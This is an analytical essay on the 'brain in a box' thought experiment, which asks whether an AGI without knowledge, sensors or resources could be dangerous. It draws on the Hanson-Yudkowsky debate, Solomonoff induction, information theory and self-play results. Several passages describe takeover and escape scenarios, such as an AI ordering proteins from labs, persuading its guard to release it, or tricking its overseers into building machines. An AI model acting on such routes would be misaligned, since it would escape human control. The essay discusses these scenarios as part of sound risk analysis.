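# The "Brain in a Box": Can a General Intelligence Without Knowledge, Sensors or Resources Be Dangerous?

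## What is the brain in a box, and what does it lack?

The brain in a box is a thought experiment about whether an artificial general intelligence that starts up cut off from the world could be dangerous. A general intelligence is a machine that can learn and pursue goals in many different environments. In the strictest version, the machine knows nothing, receives no information, and has no means of acting and no resources. Sceptics use the case to argue that people who fear a superintelligent machine assume it has knowledge it could not get. Others reply that a capable learner needs very little input, and that nobody would build such a machine and then deprive it of input.

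Much of the disagreement arises because people imagine the machine lacking different things. The strict version combines four deprivations, though a mind can have any one of them without the others. Comparisons with humans help distinguish the four, although no human case isolates one completely.

### The four deprivations

Prior knowledge is true information about the world that a system holds before it observes anything, whether it came from the system's designers or from training. The closest human example of lacking it is a newborn baby, who has never seen a tree and speaks no language. But evolution has equipped even a newborn to suck, cry and attend to faces. It also has working senses and adults who look after it, and over time it learns what it did not know at birth.

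An input channel is any route by which information about the world reaches the system, such as a camera, a text file or a typed question. An adult who lost every sense overnight would learn nothing new, but would still remember a language, some arithmetic and the way to the station, and could still think about them. The strict brain in a box is worse off, because it never had any senses and so has no memories to think about.

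An output channel is any route by which the system affects the world, including text that a person reads. A system without one is like a paralysed person who sees and understands everything but cannot move. Complete absence of output is rarer than it looks. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby, almost wholly paralysed by a stroke, dictated a book by blinking one eyelid while an assistant recited the alphabet. A system without a body can also have output. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, compares disembodied AIs to a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the Internet. Those attackers have a great deal of knowledge and a very wide output channel, so the comparison is relevant to machines without bodies but hardly at all to machines without knowledge.

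Resources are computing power, energy, time, money, equipment and helpers. An engineer cast away on an island may know exactly how a radio works, see the whole beach and have the use of both hands, but still be unable to build a radio for lack of copper wire. *Tracing the steps*, an essay on artificial intelligence and sudden takeoff, gives a more extreme example. Somebody drops a one-terabyte drive containing "the intelligence" on the savannah 50,000 years ago, and whoever finds the shiny object trades it for a piece of skin. The drive cannot think without a computer and electricity, so "no resources" has to mean nothing beyond the hardware, power and time the machine needs to run. How much of these it gets may matter a good deal.

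The deprivations also interact, because a mind can use what it has to get what it lacks. A mind that starts out ignorant can learn if it has good input, and one that can send messages can ask for equipment. Being able to act also helps a mind learn. A child learns about cups partly by dropping them, while an observer who can only watch has to wait for someone else to drop one.

### Intelligence, knowledge and power

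By stipulation, the brain in a box has intelligence but no knowledge or power, so the thought experiment makes sense only if these are three different things. Intelligence is the ability to learn and to find ways to reach goals across many environments. Knowledge is what a system has already learned or had from the start. Power is the ability to change the world in line with one's goals, and it usually requires outputs, resources and some knowledge of how to use them. Something can have one of the three without the others, as an encyclopaedia has only knowledge and a child king may have little besides power.

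Not everyone separates intelligence from knowledge. In a 2011 debate, transcribed in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, the economist Robin Hanson defined intelligence as whatever mental capacities allow us to do mental tasks. He later compared the word to "betterness", a name for a vast range of things that people care about. On that definition, a mind's store of facts and routines is part of its intelligence, so a machine that knows nothing is not very intelligent. Hanson's opponent, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, thought intelligence was more like a car, a machine with a certain design that does a certain kind of work. The narrower sense of intelligence, which separates the ability to learn from what has been learned, leaves open whether a brain in a box could be dangerous, a question that Hanson's definition nearly settles in advance.

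The usual argument for danger starts from the premise that an AI much better than people at finding ways to reach its goals will tend to reach them. Its builders may fail to give it the goals they intended. Since very different goals call for some of the same means, such as resources and survival (the thesis of instrumental convergence), an AI with the wrong goals would compete with people and would probably win. *How far can AI jump*, a sceptic's essay written after a conference of Yudkowsky's institute, divides the worry into two claims, that an AI above human level will improve itself until it takes over the world and that it will accidentally have the wrong values, and rejects both as unlikely. Neither claim explains how the machine would come to know anything about the world it is supposed to take over, and the brain in a box seems to expose this gap.

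### Where the phrase comes from

The image of a disembodied brain predates the debate. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Brain in a Box* describes it as a recurring horror theme, with examples that include H. P. Lovecraft's "The Whisperer in Darkness" (1931) and Curt Siodmak's *Donovan's Brain* (1942). In both stories, human brains keep their memories after losing their bodies. A related idea in philosophy is the brain in a vat, which receives a lifetime of false sensory input from a computer.

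The longer phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement", goes back at least to 29 June 2011, when Yudkowsky and Hanson debated in front of an audience at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Yudkowsky used it in the opening statement and credited it to an unnamed "someone else", saying, "I love that phrase, so I stole it." It referred to a scenario in which a small team combines some deep new insights with published science, goes down to its basement for a while, and writes an AI clever enough to reprogram itself. The AI then makes itself better at improving itself, a process known as an intelligence explosion or, in this debate, "foom". The basement represents the small size of the project. Yudkowsky and Hanson were debating whether such a small project could overtake everybody else, and Yudkowsky did not describe the machine as lacking data.

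Replying a few minutes later, Hanson stressed the machine's ignorance, describing a thing that "hardly knows anything" and can hardly do anything, but soon afterwards can take over the world. In a written summary on 3 July, the machine again starts out "knowing almost nothing" and after a few weeks knows more than the rest of the world put together. Hanson considered this the implausible part. Hanson argued that a mind's power comes mainly from its content, the mass of facts, routines and strategies it holds, and only slightly from its architecture, or basic design. On this view, a box that has to rediscover the whole world by itself starts far behind and stays there, unless it has an almost inconceivable advantage at learning. Hanson compared the story to that of Captain Nemo, who invents submarines and undersea cities on an island with a handful of companions.

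Yudkowsky answered that the AI would take a large amount of content off the Internet, in a form it could understand and absorb very quickly. After working out how proteins fold, it would email a DNA sequence to one of the laboratories that make proteins to order and ship them within 72 hours. The basement AI would therefore be ignorant only until it had done its reading, and it would use other people's equipment. One can fairly doubt that any machine could read that fast and that well, but that doubt concerns the speed of learning. The audience favoured Yudkowsky 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson 33 to 32 after it, when many more people were undecided.

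Later writers have mostly used the phrase in Yudkowsky's sense. Steven Byrnes, who took it as the subtitle of *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), uses it to mean a small team with very little computing power. He expects that something like one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch. Such an AI would start in a random state and know nothing, but it would take in data during training.

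The brain in a box is sometimes confused with the AI-box experiment, another of Yudkowsky's thought experiments, in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to persuade another, playing its guard, to let it out. BetaNews' *AI to humanity* (2015) describes the premise as a superintelligent AI in a box that keeps it from the outside world, and includes Yudkowsky's suggestion that any sufficiently advanced intelligence would be irresistibly persuasive. In this experiment the box is meant to confine the AI, which knows a great deal and can converse with its guard. One commenter on *Tracing the steps* mixes up the two, recalling the 2011 scenario as an attempt to contain a potential superintelligence by isolating it. The transcript does not support that reading, since the AI in Yudkowsky's basement goes straight onto the Internet.

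| Version | Prior knowledge | Input | Output | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict brain in a box | None | None | None | Only what it needs to run |
| Yudkowsky's basement AI | Little at first | The Internet | Email, orders to laboratories | A small project's computers, then other people's equipment |
| AI-box experiment | Extensive | The guard's messages | Text that the guard reads | Its own hardware, and the guard if persuaded |
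| Brain in a vat | A lifetime's beliefs, mostly false | Plentiful but false | None that reaches the real world | Whatever keeps it alive |

### Kruel's sceptical case

*Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* (2011), by Alexander Kruel, was an early full statement of the sceptical position. It appeared in the same year as the debate, on LessWrong, a discussion site where many of Yudkowsky's readers gathered. Kruel objected that believers in catastrophic risk treat intelligence as a "cornucopia", a black box that pours out novelty, and compared it instead to a searchlight. More intelligence makes the light reach further, but the remaining discoveries may also lie further and further apart, and an explosion requires the reach to grow faster than the gaps. Kruel saw no reason to assume that it would. Much past discovery looked to Kruel like luck, and even Einstein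 was lucky to be born at the right time. Kruel did not think the case justified putting the probability of an intelligence explosion comfortably above 1 per cent.

This seems right as an objection to confidence. It is a weaker argument for the opposite conclusion, because the searchlight is compatible with either answer and Kruel measures neither the reach nor the gaps.

The post's most relevant argument about the brain in a box concerns feedback. Enthusiasts often cited AIXI, the mathematician Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, as proof that a simple algorithm could in principle reach superhuman intelligence. Kruel accepted this but denied that it had much to do with practice. Kruel argued that induction alone might yield all sorts of abilities given unlimited computing power, but that a real system must rely on slow feedback from its environment. One of Kruel's examples was a computer emulation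 of an adult human mind that has an Internet connection and wants to become a pick-up artist. It would need at least some sort of avatar, and then it would have to wait for a lot of responses. An emulated toddler would find this harder, and an abstract artificial intelligence, which lacks even the "hard coded capabilities" of a toddler, would find it hardest. Kruel asked what prevents a boxed emulation of a toddler from becoming a master of social engineering, the manipulation of people, in a very short time.

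Kruel leaves this as a question. Made explicit, the argument behind it seems to be something like the following:

1. Skill at manipulating people requires feedback from people.
2. That feedback arrives at the pace of the environment, however fast the learner thinks.
3. A boxed toddler could not, for this reason, become a master manipulator in a very short time.
4. A new artificial intelligence would start with less than a toddler has.
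5. Therefore a new artificial intelligence could not become a master manipulator in a very short time either.

Premise 3 is hard to deny, but the reason it gives may be the wrong one. Perhaps the emulation fails because a toddler's brain is immature, in which case its failure tells us little about a machine that reasons like an adult or better. Premise 2 is also weaker than it looks. It holds for feedback that the learner can get only by having conversations, one at a time, but a machine can also read the enormous number of existing records of other people's conversations at its own speed. How far reading can replace practice is an open question at this point in the argument. Even if the conclusion stands, it is only about how long it takes to learn manipulation, since real toddlers grow up and a few of them become very accomplished manipulators.

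As another example, Kruel asked why nobody had seen a learning algorithm teach itself chess from the rules alone. A later commenter replied that one now had, using only the rules and games against itself. This refutes the example but weakens the general point less. The rules of chess completely and accurately describe the only world in which a chess program has to act, so the program can produce its own feedback without observing anything outside. A machine that doesn't know the rules of its world can't do this.

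On resources, Kruel argued that the explosion story is circular. To improve itself quickly, the AI needs more hardware. To get it, the AI must buy into chip manufacturers or trick people into building things for it, and people will ask questions. It has to manage all this with the intelligence it has before the improvement. For this reason, Kruel thought the absence of advanced nanotechnology was an immense blow to the whole idea. The argument assumes that the AI's first version can't already earn or persuade its way to more hardware, and that it can't improve itself through better software on the same machine. Kruel also doubted that most designs would expand without limit, reasoning that engineers able to build such an AI would hardly forget to limit its use of time, space and energy. This disagreement is about the AI's goals, so it would remain even if the machine knew everything.

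*A Road Map to Strong Intelligence* (2020) later made the point about feedback more specific, disputing the story in which a new AI reads every book ever written and then builds an improved version of itself. It argues that data alone is not a source of knowledge, because the system would first have to learn what words mean by interacting with reality and being taught by humans. If that were so, Yudkowsky's basement AI could not catch up simply by going online. Large language models count heavily against the strong form of this claim because they learn most of what they know about words from text, although people do a good deal of teaching in the later stages of their training.

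Three claims need separate tests. The first is that a fully deprived mind is harmless. Without outputs, it can't affect anything outside while it stays in the box, but it might still work something out by thinking, and somebody might later connect it. The second is that a mind with only a little input would stay ignorant, or at least learn no faster than the world around it supplies feedback. Experiments on learning and the theory of how much an observation can reveal are both relevant here. The third is that the arguments for catastrophic risk assume the machine has knowledge without explaining how it got it. Assessing this claim requires checking where the machine's knowledge is supposed to come from in each argument.

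## What can a mind with no input work out by thinking?

A mind with no input could in principle work out a great deal of logic and mathematics, but almost nothing about the world it is in. It could prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers without observing anything, because that is true however the world is. Facts such as whether there are trees, how strong gravity is and who owns the building depend on how the world turned out, so a mind can't reach them by reasoning from nothing.

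How a program behaves is a mathematical question. Given a program and enough time, a mind can follow the instructions one by one and see what they have produced after a thousand steps, though Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Much of theoretical physics is also mathematical, because it consists of working out what would follow if a law held. A boxed mind that happened to consider an inverse-square law of attraction could prove that one body can travel round another in an ellipse, but it couldn't find out whether any bodies exist or whether they attract each other.

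All this assumes that something without senses can think, which many philosophers have denied. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, defends the possibility of a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never had the capacity to sense. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna described a similar case, the floating man, who comes into existence fully formed in empty air, sees and touches nothing, and is still sure that he exists. Chalmers thinks it very likely that a human born without any working sense would never develop the ability to think. But he finds nothing in the nature of thought that puts the same limit on every possible mind. He imagines a system that begins with arithmetic, judges that one plus one is two, and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes.

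### Prediction before the first observation

A very clever mind might hope to do better by working out which worlds are likely. Solomonoff induction is an idealised version of this. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue for it as a general framework for learning from experience. The method predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, which is less restrictive than it sounds, since one can code almost any observation in digits. Every computer program counts as a hypothesis about what is producing the sequence, and shorter programs count for more. The probability of a sequence x is

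M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

where |p| is the length of program p in bits and the sum covers every program whose output begins with x, counting each program only up to the point at which it has printed x. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program a weight of 1/1,048,576, so ten extra bits reduce a hypothesis's weight by a factor of about a thousand. To predict whether the next digit will be a 1, one divides the probability of the sequence with a 1 added by the probability of the sequence so far. Learning is a matter of elimination. When a digit arrives, every program that would have printed the other digit drops out, and the survivors share the probability between them.

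With data, the method is very powerful. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, sets out a proof that a weighted mixture of predictors never does much worse than any predictor in the mixture. If a predictor starts with a weight of 2^(−100), the mixture's total logarithmic loss exceeds that predictor's by at most 100 bits, however long the sequence. Without data, x is the empty sequence, so no program has been ruled out and the method has only its prior, the weights it started with. Even its forecast for the first digit depends on the programming language used to measure program length, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Data from any source that a computer could simulate will eventually correct for a poor choice of language, but a mind with no input never receives that data.

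AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, chooses actions as well as making predictions. In an abstract reprinted in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), Hutter explains that decision theory solves the problem of how to act if one knows the true probabilities, and that Solomonoff's theory deals with the case in which one doesn't. For each course of action, AIXI adds up the rewards predicted by every program consistent with its observations so far, weighted by program length, and it picks the action with the highest total. At its first move it has received nothing, so its choice depends only on the prior. In a strict box every later move would be like the first, since AIXI learns only from observations and rewards that reach it from outside. But a channel that delivered only zeros would give it data, because an unbroken run of zeros is strong evidence against any world that should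 have produced some ones.

Nobody could build either of these ideal reasoners. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that no predictor a computer can run will learn every pattern a computer can produce, and Sterkenburg gives a short version of the argument. For any such predictor, a computer can produce a sequence that the predictor never learns. At each step, the computer runs the predictor and writes down a digit to which the predictor gave a probability of no more than one half. A real mind in a box would therefore fall short of the ideal, and even the ideal starts with only its prior.

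### What processing can't add

Information theory gives a limit that doesn't depend on Solomonoff's method or any other. Suppose that W is some feature of the world, X is the data a mind has, and Y is anything that the mind produces from X by calculation, with or without random choices. By the data-processing inequality, which Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) discuss in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*,

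I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I stands for mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another on average. Thinking can lose information about the world but can't add any. If X has no connection with W, the right-hand side is zero, so the left-hand side is zero too. A million years of thought would leave the mind as ignorant of W as it was at the start.

Suppose a plan will work only if the mind is right about 20 independent yes-or-no facts, each as likely to be true as false. With no input, the mind can only guess, and its chance of getting all 20 right is 1 in 2^20, or 1 in 1,048,576. Being more intelligent doesn't improve the odds. If the mind can test each choice separately, 20 trials are enough, because each result supplies one of the 20 missing bits. If it can only carry out the whole plan and see whether it succeeds, it will need about 524,000 attempts on average,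 because each failure rules out only one combination. The first failure provides only about 0.0000014 bits.

The example overstates the mind's chances in one respect, because a mind that knew nothing about the world wouldn't know which 20 questions to ask. But it also leaves out two ways that thinking could improve those chances without any new information. Facts are often connected, and if the mind could prove that 15 of the answers follow from the other five, its chance of guessing them all right would rise to 1 in 32. It might also find a plan that works however most of the facts turn out. Good hunches would help too. A mind whose guesses were right nine times out of ten would get all 20 right about 12 per cent of the time, but guesses that good would amount to prior knowledge, unless they were extraordinary luck.

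### Why computing is still worth doing

For a mind with limited computing power, working out a consequence of what it already knows can be as informative as reading it in a book. The data-processing inequality can seem to imply otherwise. Every truth about good chess follows from the rules, so a beginner who has just learned them would already have all the information that a grandmaster has. Finzi and colleagues trace the problem to classical information theory's assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. Such an observer would see every consequence of the rules at once.

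Their own measure, epiplexity, takes the observer's limits into account. It separates the structure that an observer can find in some data from the part that looks random to that observer. One considers all the programs that can model the data X within a time limit and chooses the program P with the smallest value of

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

which is the length of the program plus the average number of bits it takes to specify the data with the program's help. Epiplexity is |P|, the length of the winning program. The other term is the apparent randomness. Changing the time limit can change both, so the same data may look like noise to a slow observer and be full of patterns for a fast one.

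Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata to show that computation can create structure. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each on or off, that changes in steps according to a fixed rule about each cell and its two neighbours. They started rows of 64 cells at random, ran a rule for 48 steps, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. The models quickly learned to predict rule 15 perfectly, and there was little to learn. They made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54 they kept improving as training continued, and learned a good deal of structure. All three rules are equally short, so the differences came from what happened when they ran.

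A boxed mind could run such rules indefinitely and become an expert on them. Epiplexity measures how much structure an observer extracts, but Finzi and colleagues note that it doesn't measure whether that structure is relevant to any particular task. The mind would know a lot about rule 54 but not whether its own world worked like that.

### Learning a game from its rules

Board games are the best-known examples of a machine learning without human data. Silver and Hassabis's *AlphaGo Zero* (October 2017) described a DeepMind program that started with an untrained neural network that played Go at random. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had trained on thousands of human games, but this one used none. It played 4.9 million games against itself in the first three days, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*. It then won 100 games to 0 against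 the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days it had overtaken AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier version.

In December a more general program, AlphaZero, did the same for chess and the Japanese game of shogi. As Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) explain in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, its network takes a position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. During training, the program ran 800 simulations before each move, favouring moves that looked promising or that it had seldom tried, and then chose a move according to how often the simulations had used it. After a game, the training procedure adjusted the network to bring its estimates closer to the actual result and its move probabilities closer to how often the search had tried each move. Searching ahead usually finds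 better moves than the network does alone, so this training usually pushed the network towards better moves.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. After nine hours and 44 million training games, it played a 100-game match against Stockfish, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. The training took more computation than the hours suggest, since DeepMind used 5,000 specialised processors to generate the training games and another 64 to train the network.

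Both programs knew more than a brain in a box would. Silver and colleagues write that AlphaZero had "perfect knowledge of the game rules", which it used to work out the position after any sequence of moves, to recognise the end of a game and to score it. The rules of chess fully describe the world a chess player acts in, so AlphaZero started with the equivalent of the answers that the mind with the 20-fact plan lacked. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a network trained for chess can't play Go well, although the same method can learn both games. A boxed mind could simulate any number of universes in this way, but it wouldn't know which of them to practise for.

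### Self-play and proof with language models

Later work took self-play beyond board games. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a language model set programming puzzles for itself and then solve them. In each puzzle, the model has to work out a program, its input or its output from information about the other two. A Python interpreter runs the code and checks the answer. The model gets no reward for setting a puzzle it always or never solves, and the most reward for setting one it solves only occasionally. After this training, it scored an average of 1.8 points higher across coding and mathematics tests than earlier models trained on tens of thousands of examples that people had selected.

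The "Zero Data" in the paper's subtitle means no data beyond the enormous amount of human text and code the model had trained on before it set its first puzzle. Like AlphaZero, it also had a complete set of rules, which the interpreter supplied. The earlier training seems to have mattered. A model with extra training in code began self-play 3.6 points behind its ordinary counterpart in mathematics and ended 0.7 points ahead. Larger models also gained more from self-play. Versions with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, though size affects how well a model learns as well as how much it knows.

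The proofs that AI systems found in 2026 are much stronger evidence of how far reasoning can go without experiments. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. They proved that the equations can lead to infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. In October, Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that one of its internal models, working without human input, had found the core of a new method for a central problem in logic. The method is faster than a widely used hypothesis in computer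 science allows.

These are discoveries about equations and algorithms. Only measurement can show how far real water obeys the Navier–Stokes equations, so the proof can't show that water can reach an infinite speed. The 2026 models had also learned from human text, which gave them the definitions, the standard techniques and a sense of which problems were worth attacking. A mind in a strict box would have to invent all of these, which took people thousands of years. AlphaZero learned without human examples, but in a very small world whose rules it was given. A blank mind might eventually prove the same theorems, since it would need no observations, but none of these results indicates how long that would take.

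### Could the mind study itself?

A mind without senses can still study itself. Chalmers suggests that a pure thinker able to observe its own thoughts could form theories about what causes them, and might develop "a small empirical science" to explain their patterns. A machine that could also read its code and examine its hardware would have more evidence. It could infer from its own existence that computers are possible in its world. Code that no longer does anything would suggest that somebody had revised the program, and a comment in English would provide a small sample of a human language. If the machine could compare the timing of different operations or count memory errors, it might learn a little physics.

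Whether any of this counts as input is debatable. If an input channel is any route by which information about the world reaches the system, reading the code seems to qualify, since people wrote it and it reflects their choices. The code could equally be described as prior knowledge that the mind hasn't looked at yet. The data-processing inequality applies either way. X now consists of the code and the hardware, and the mind can extract no more information about the world than they contain.

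A mind with no input might learn very little about the world by inspecting its own code. A learning program of 10,000 bytes contains 80,000 bits, so the mind can get at most 80,000 bits of information about anything from it, and probably far fewer about anything useful. The plan in the earlier example needed only 20 bits, so a small amount of information could be enough if it happened to be about the right facts, but there is no particular reason why a short, general learning program should contain them. A trained network is different because training leaves a great deal of information about the data in the network's connections, so a system that includes one already has prior knowledge. The strict thought experiment must therefore also stipulate that the mind either can't inspect itself or would find almost nothing about the outside world if it did.

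### Thinking about a world one has never met

Putnam's work on meaning raises a more radical doubt about whether a mind with no input could even have thoughts about our world. In *Brains in a vat*, Putnam imagines an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Putnam argues that this resemblance doesn't make the trail a drawing of Churchill, because the ant has never seen him and didn't intend to depict him. According to Steinitz's (1994) summary in *Brains in a Vat*, Putnam relies on the principle that a word can refer to an object only if the object has some causal connection with the use of the word.

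Putnam applied this to the brain in a vat, whose experiences all come from a computer. Its word "vat" has the wrong sort of causal history to refer to real vats, so when the brain thinks "I am a brain in a vat", it doesn't express the truth that an outsider would express in those words. Putnam concluded that supposing you are such a brain is self-refuting. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* says it is still far from clear what the argument proves. The underlying view, called content externalism, is a bigger problem for the brain in a box, which doesn't even have a computer sending it signals. If thoughts get their content from the thinker's causal surroundings, a mind that nothing outside it has ever affected can't think about water, London or the engineer who might switch it off.

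Chalmers agrees that having the concept of water plausibly requires some connection with water. But the arguments for externalism give no reason to think that a mind needs a connection with anything outside it to think that two plus two is four, and Chalmers believes the same is true of concepts such as cause, law, part and object. With these concepts, a pure thinker could describe possible worlds by their structure. For example, it could suppose that there are three quantities related by certain laws, or that something distinct from itself causes its thoughts. It could also pick out water indirectly, as whatever stuff has a certain set of properties. But it couldn't fully grasp what red is, and it arguably couldn't think about Barack Obama except as whoever fits some description.

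The reply seems right as far as it goes, but the mind would still have no information about which structure is the actual one. It might have worked out a description of our world along with countless others, but only the prior would distinguish that description from the rest. For planning, this is the same difficulty as the 20 unknown facts, on a vastly larger scale.

Putnam's obstacle would also start to disappear once somebody gave the mind an input channel. Chalmers argues that text alone can supply the causal link, so a system that reads enough sentences about Obama can come to think about him. A mind that had spent a long time describing possible worlds might then have an advantage over one that hadn't, because it would already have worked out what to expect to observe in many of them and could start ruling out the wrong ones with the first message it received.

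## How much could it learn from a few images?

A very capable mind could learn a surprising amount from a few images, probably including that its surroundings contain solid objects in three-dimensional space. It might also think of the correct laws of physics, but the images would give it little reason to prefer them to many other possible laws. The best-known claim on the subject comes from Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story in which humanity is in the position of the machine in the box.

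### The story and its claim

The story takes place in a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars begin to change in brightness, one each second, and each becomes exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer, so each change can be read as one bit. People soon notice that the bits form groups of 32 and that the sequence roughly repeats after 16,384 bits, or 512 groups, so they arrange the groups in a grid with 512 in each row. The flickering stops after about seven weeks, when the grid has 256 rows and contains 4,194,304 bits.

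The second grid arrives ten years later. By then two theories have survived, that the first grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space and that it encodes a cellular automaton. The second grid fits small movements of the five-dimensional objects and looks nothing like the next state of any leading automaton. Physicists revise their equations after the third grid provides information about acceleration. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect. Humanity turns out to live in a simulation run by aliens who are not very intelligent and for whom a day lasts more than a hundred million human years. People eventually persuade the aliens to give them Internet access, then trick one alien into mixing the ingredients for tiny self-assembling machines.

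Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. The claim that started the argument is about a Bayesian superintelligence, a machine that starts with prior probabilities and revises them correctly as evidence arrives. Yudkowsky says that such a machine, connected to a webcam, would invent general relativity "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple". General relativity, Einstein's theory of 1915, explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. Yudkowsky allows that Newtonian mechanics might still be the dominant hypothesis, but says that relativity would be "under direct consideration". He adds that the machine might guess it from the first frame, if that frame also showed a bent blade of grass.

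Yudkowsky accepts that a finite amount of data can reveal only a limited amount. On average, one extra bit can't eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and a bit that is uncorrelated with some quantity reveals nothing about it. But repeated halving narrows the possibilities quickly, and one grid in the story contains enough bits for more than four million halvings. He would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence would never come close to this limit.

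The story is fiction, so its physicists succeed because the author decided they would. They also have advantages that a newly started machine would lack, including their civilisation's mathematics, computers and scientific habits, and ten years to think about each grid. The images alone don't give them any power over the aliens. The physicists can take over only after the aliens start teaching them a language and tell them how to signal back, and after they learn a great deal from alien physics papers. A reader could accept everything in the story about the grids and still think a machine with only a few images would be harmless.

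### Thinking of a theory and having reason to believe it

Yudkowsky's phrase "under direct consideration" suggests that the three frames would move general relativity from an endless list of possible theories to a short one. He doesn't say they would make it probable. If he meant only that the mind would have thought of relativity, his claim would be true, but the apple would contribute nothing. The theory's equations are mathematics, so a mind that spent long enough listing possible worlds would include it before seeing anything, without having any reason to believe it. Whether the frames could move relativity to a short list depends on how well they distinguish it from its rivals.

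Bayes's rule shows how evidence changes the odds between two theories. If R is relativity, N is Newton's theory and D is the data in the frames,

P(R | D) / P(N | D) = [P(R) / P(N)] × [P(D | R) / P(D | N)]

The left-hand side is the odds after seeing the frames. The first factor on the right is the odds beforehand, and the last is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more strongly one theory predicted those frames than the other. If both theories predict the same pixels, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. A mind that began by thinking relativity a thousand times less probable than Newton's theory would still think so after three frames or three million. The frames could still make both theories more probable by ruling out others, such as a law that apples fall at a constant speed.

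For a falling apple, the ratio is practically 1. When an apple drops one metre, the two theories' predictions of its position differ by roughly 10^(−16) metres, less than the width of a proton. If a webcam 1,920 pixels wide views a scene one metre across, each pixel covers about half a millimetre. Relativity could therefore reach the short list only if the mind's prior already favoured it or something else in the picture supported it.

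### titotal's rebuttal

titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, published a detailed rebuttal in 2023. It interprets the passage more strongly than the wording requires, taking it to mean that three frames of the apple would make Newtonian gravity highly probable and that one frame each of the apple and the grass would give relativity a decent probability. For titotal, a monkey at a typewriter could write down the right equations, so what matters is whether the mind has learned something it can use.

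The rebuttal assumes that the mind can work out how the file encodes a picture, and it concedes that a first image rules out an enormous number of possible worlds. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, points near the middle of the red patch will move further than those near its edge. Some markings will disappear at one side while new ones appear at the other. From this the mind could guess that the patch is a solid three-dimensional object projected onto a flat picture. A third frame would show that objects can speed up.

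After that, each frame adds less, because earlier frames make most of its content predictable. At 30 frames a second, an apple released at the first frame has fallen about 5 millimetres by the second and 22 by the third. These three positions give one measurement of the apple's acceleration, but checking whether it is constant takes a fourth frame, because some constant acceleration will fit any three positions. By the twenty-first frame, as titotal argues, the mind has little left to learn from the fall. Pixel counts can mislead for the same reason, since a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on captures hardly more than a toy camera would.

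The visible evidence also seems to count against Newton's law of gravity, in which all masses attract each other. Two apples dropped side by side fall in the same direction at the same rate and don't visibly approach each other. To explain this with Newton's law, the mind has to suppose that something outside the picture is about 10^25 times heavier than an apple and has its centre millions of times further away than anything in view. People know it is the Earth, but nothing in the picture identifies it.

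The attraction between the apples is far too weak to see. For two apples of 0.1 kilograms with their centres half a metre apart, Newton's law gives

F = Gm²/r² = (6.67 × 10^(−11)) × 0.1² / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10^(−12) newtons

Dividing the force by the mass of one apple gives an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10^(−11) metres per second squared. titotal mistakenly gives the acceleration the same numerical value as the force, about 2 × 10^(−12), which is more than ten times too small. With the correct figure, each apple would move about 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds, not the tenth of a nanometre in the post, and the apples would take about 30 hours to meet in a vacuum, not five days. The conclusion still holds by a wide margin, since 1.3 nanometres is about a 400,000th of a pixel. titotal estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, which is more than seven billion times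 the force between the two apples.

A mind could try to detect so small an effect by averaging over many videos. Suppose the apples floated in a vacuum, the mind could measure the gap between them to a hundredth of a pixel with purely random errors, and it began by thinking attraction a million times less likely than no attraction. It would need roughly 100 million ten-second clips, or 33 years of footage, to consider the two equally likely. In real air, even that wouldn't be enough. Two neighbouring apples change the flow of air around them, which might push them together slightly every time, and averaging doesn't remove an error that is always in the same direction. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between lead balls in the 1790s by building an apparatus that kept such disturbances out.

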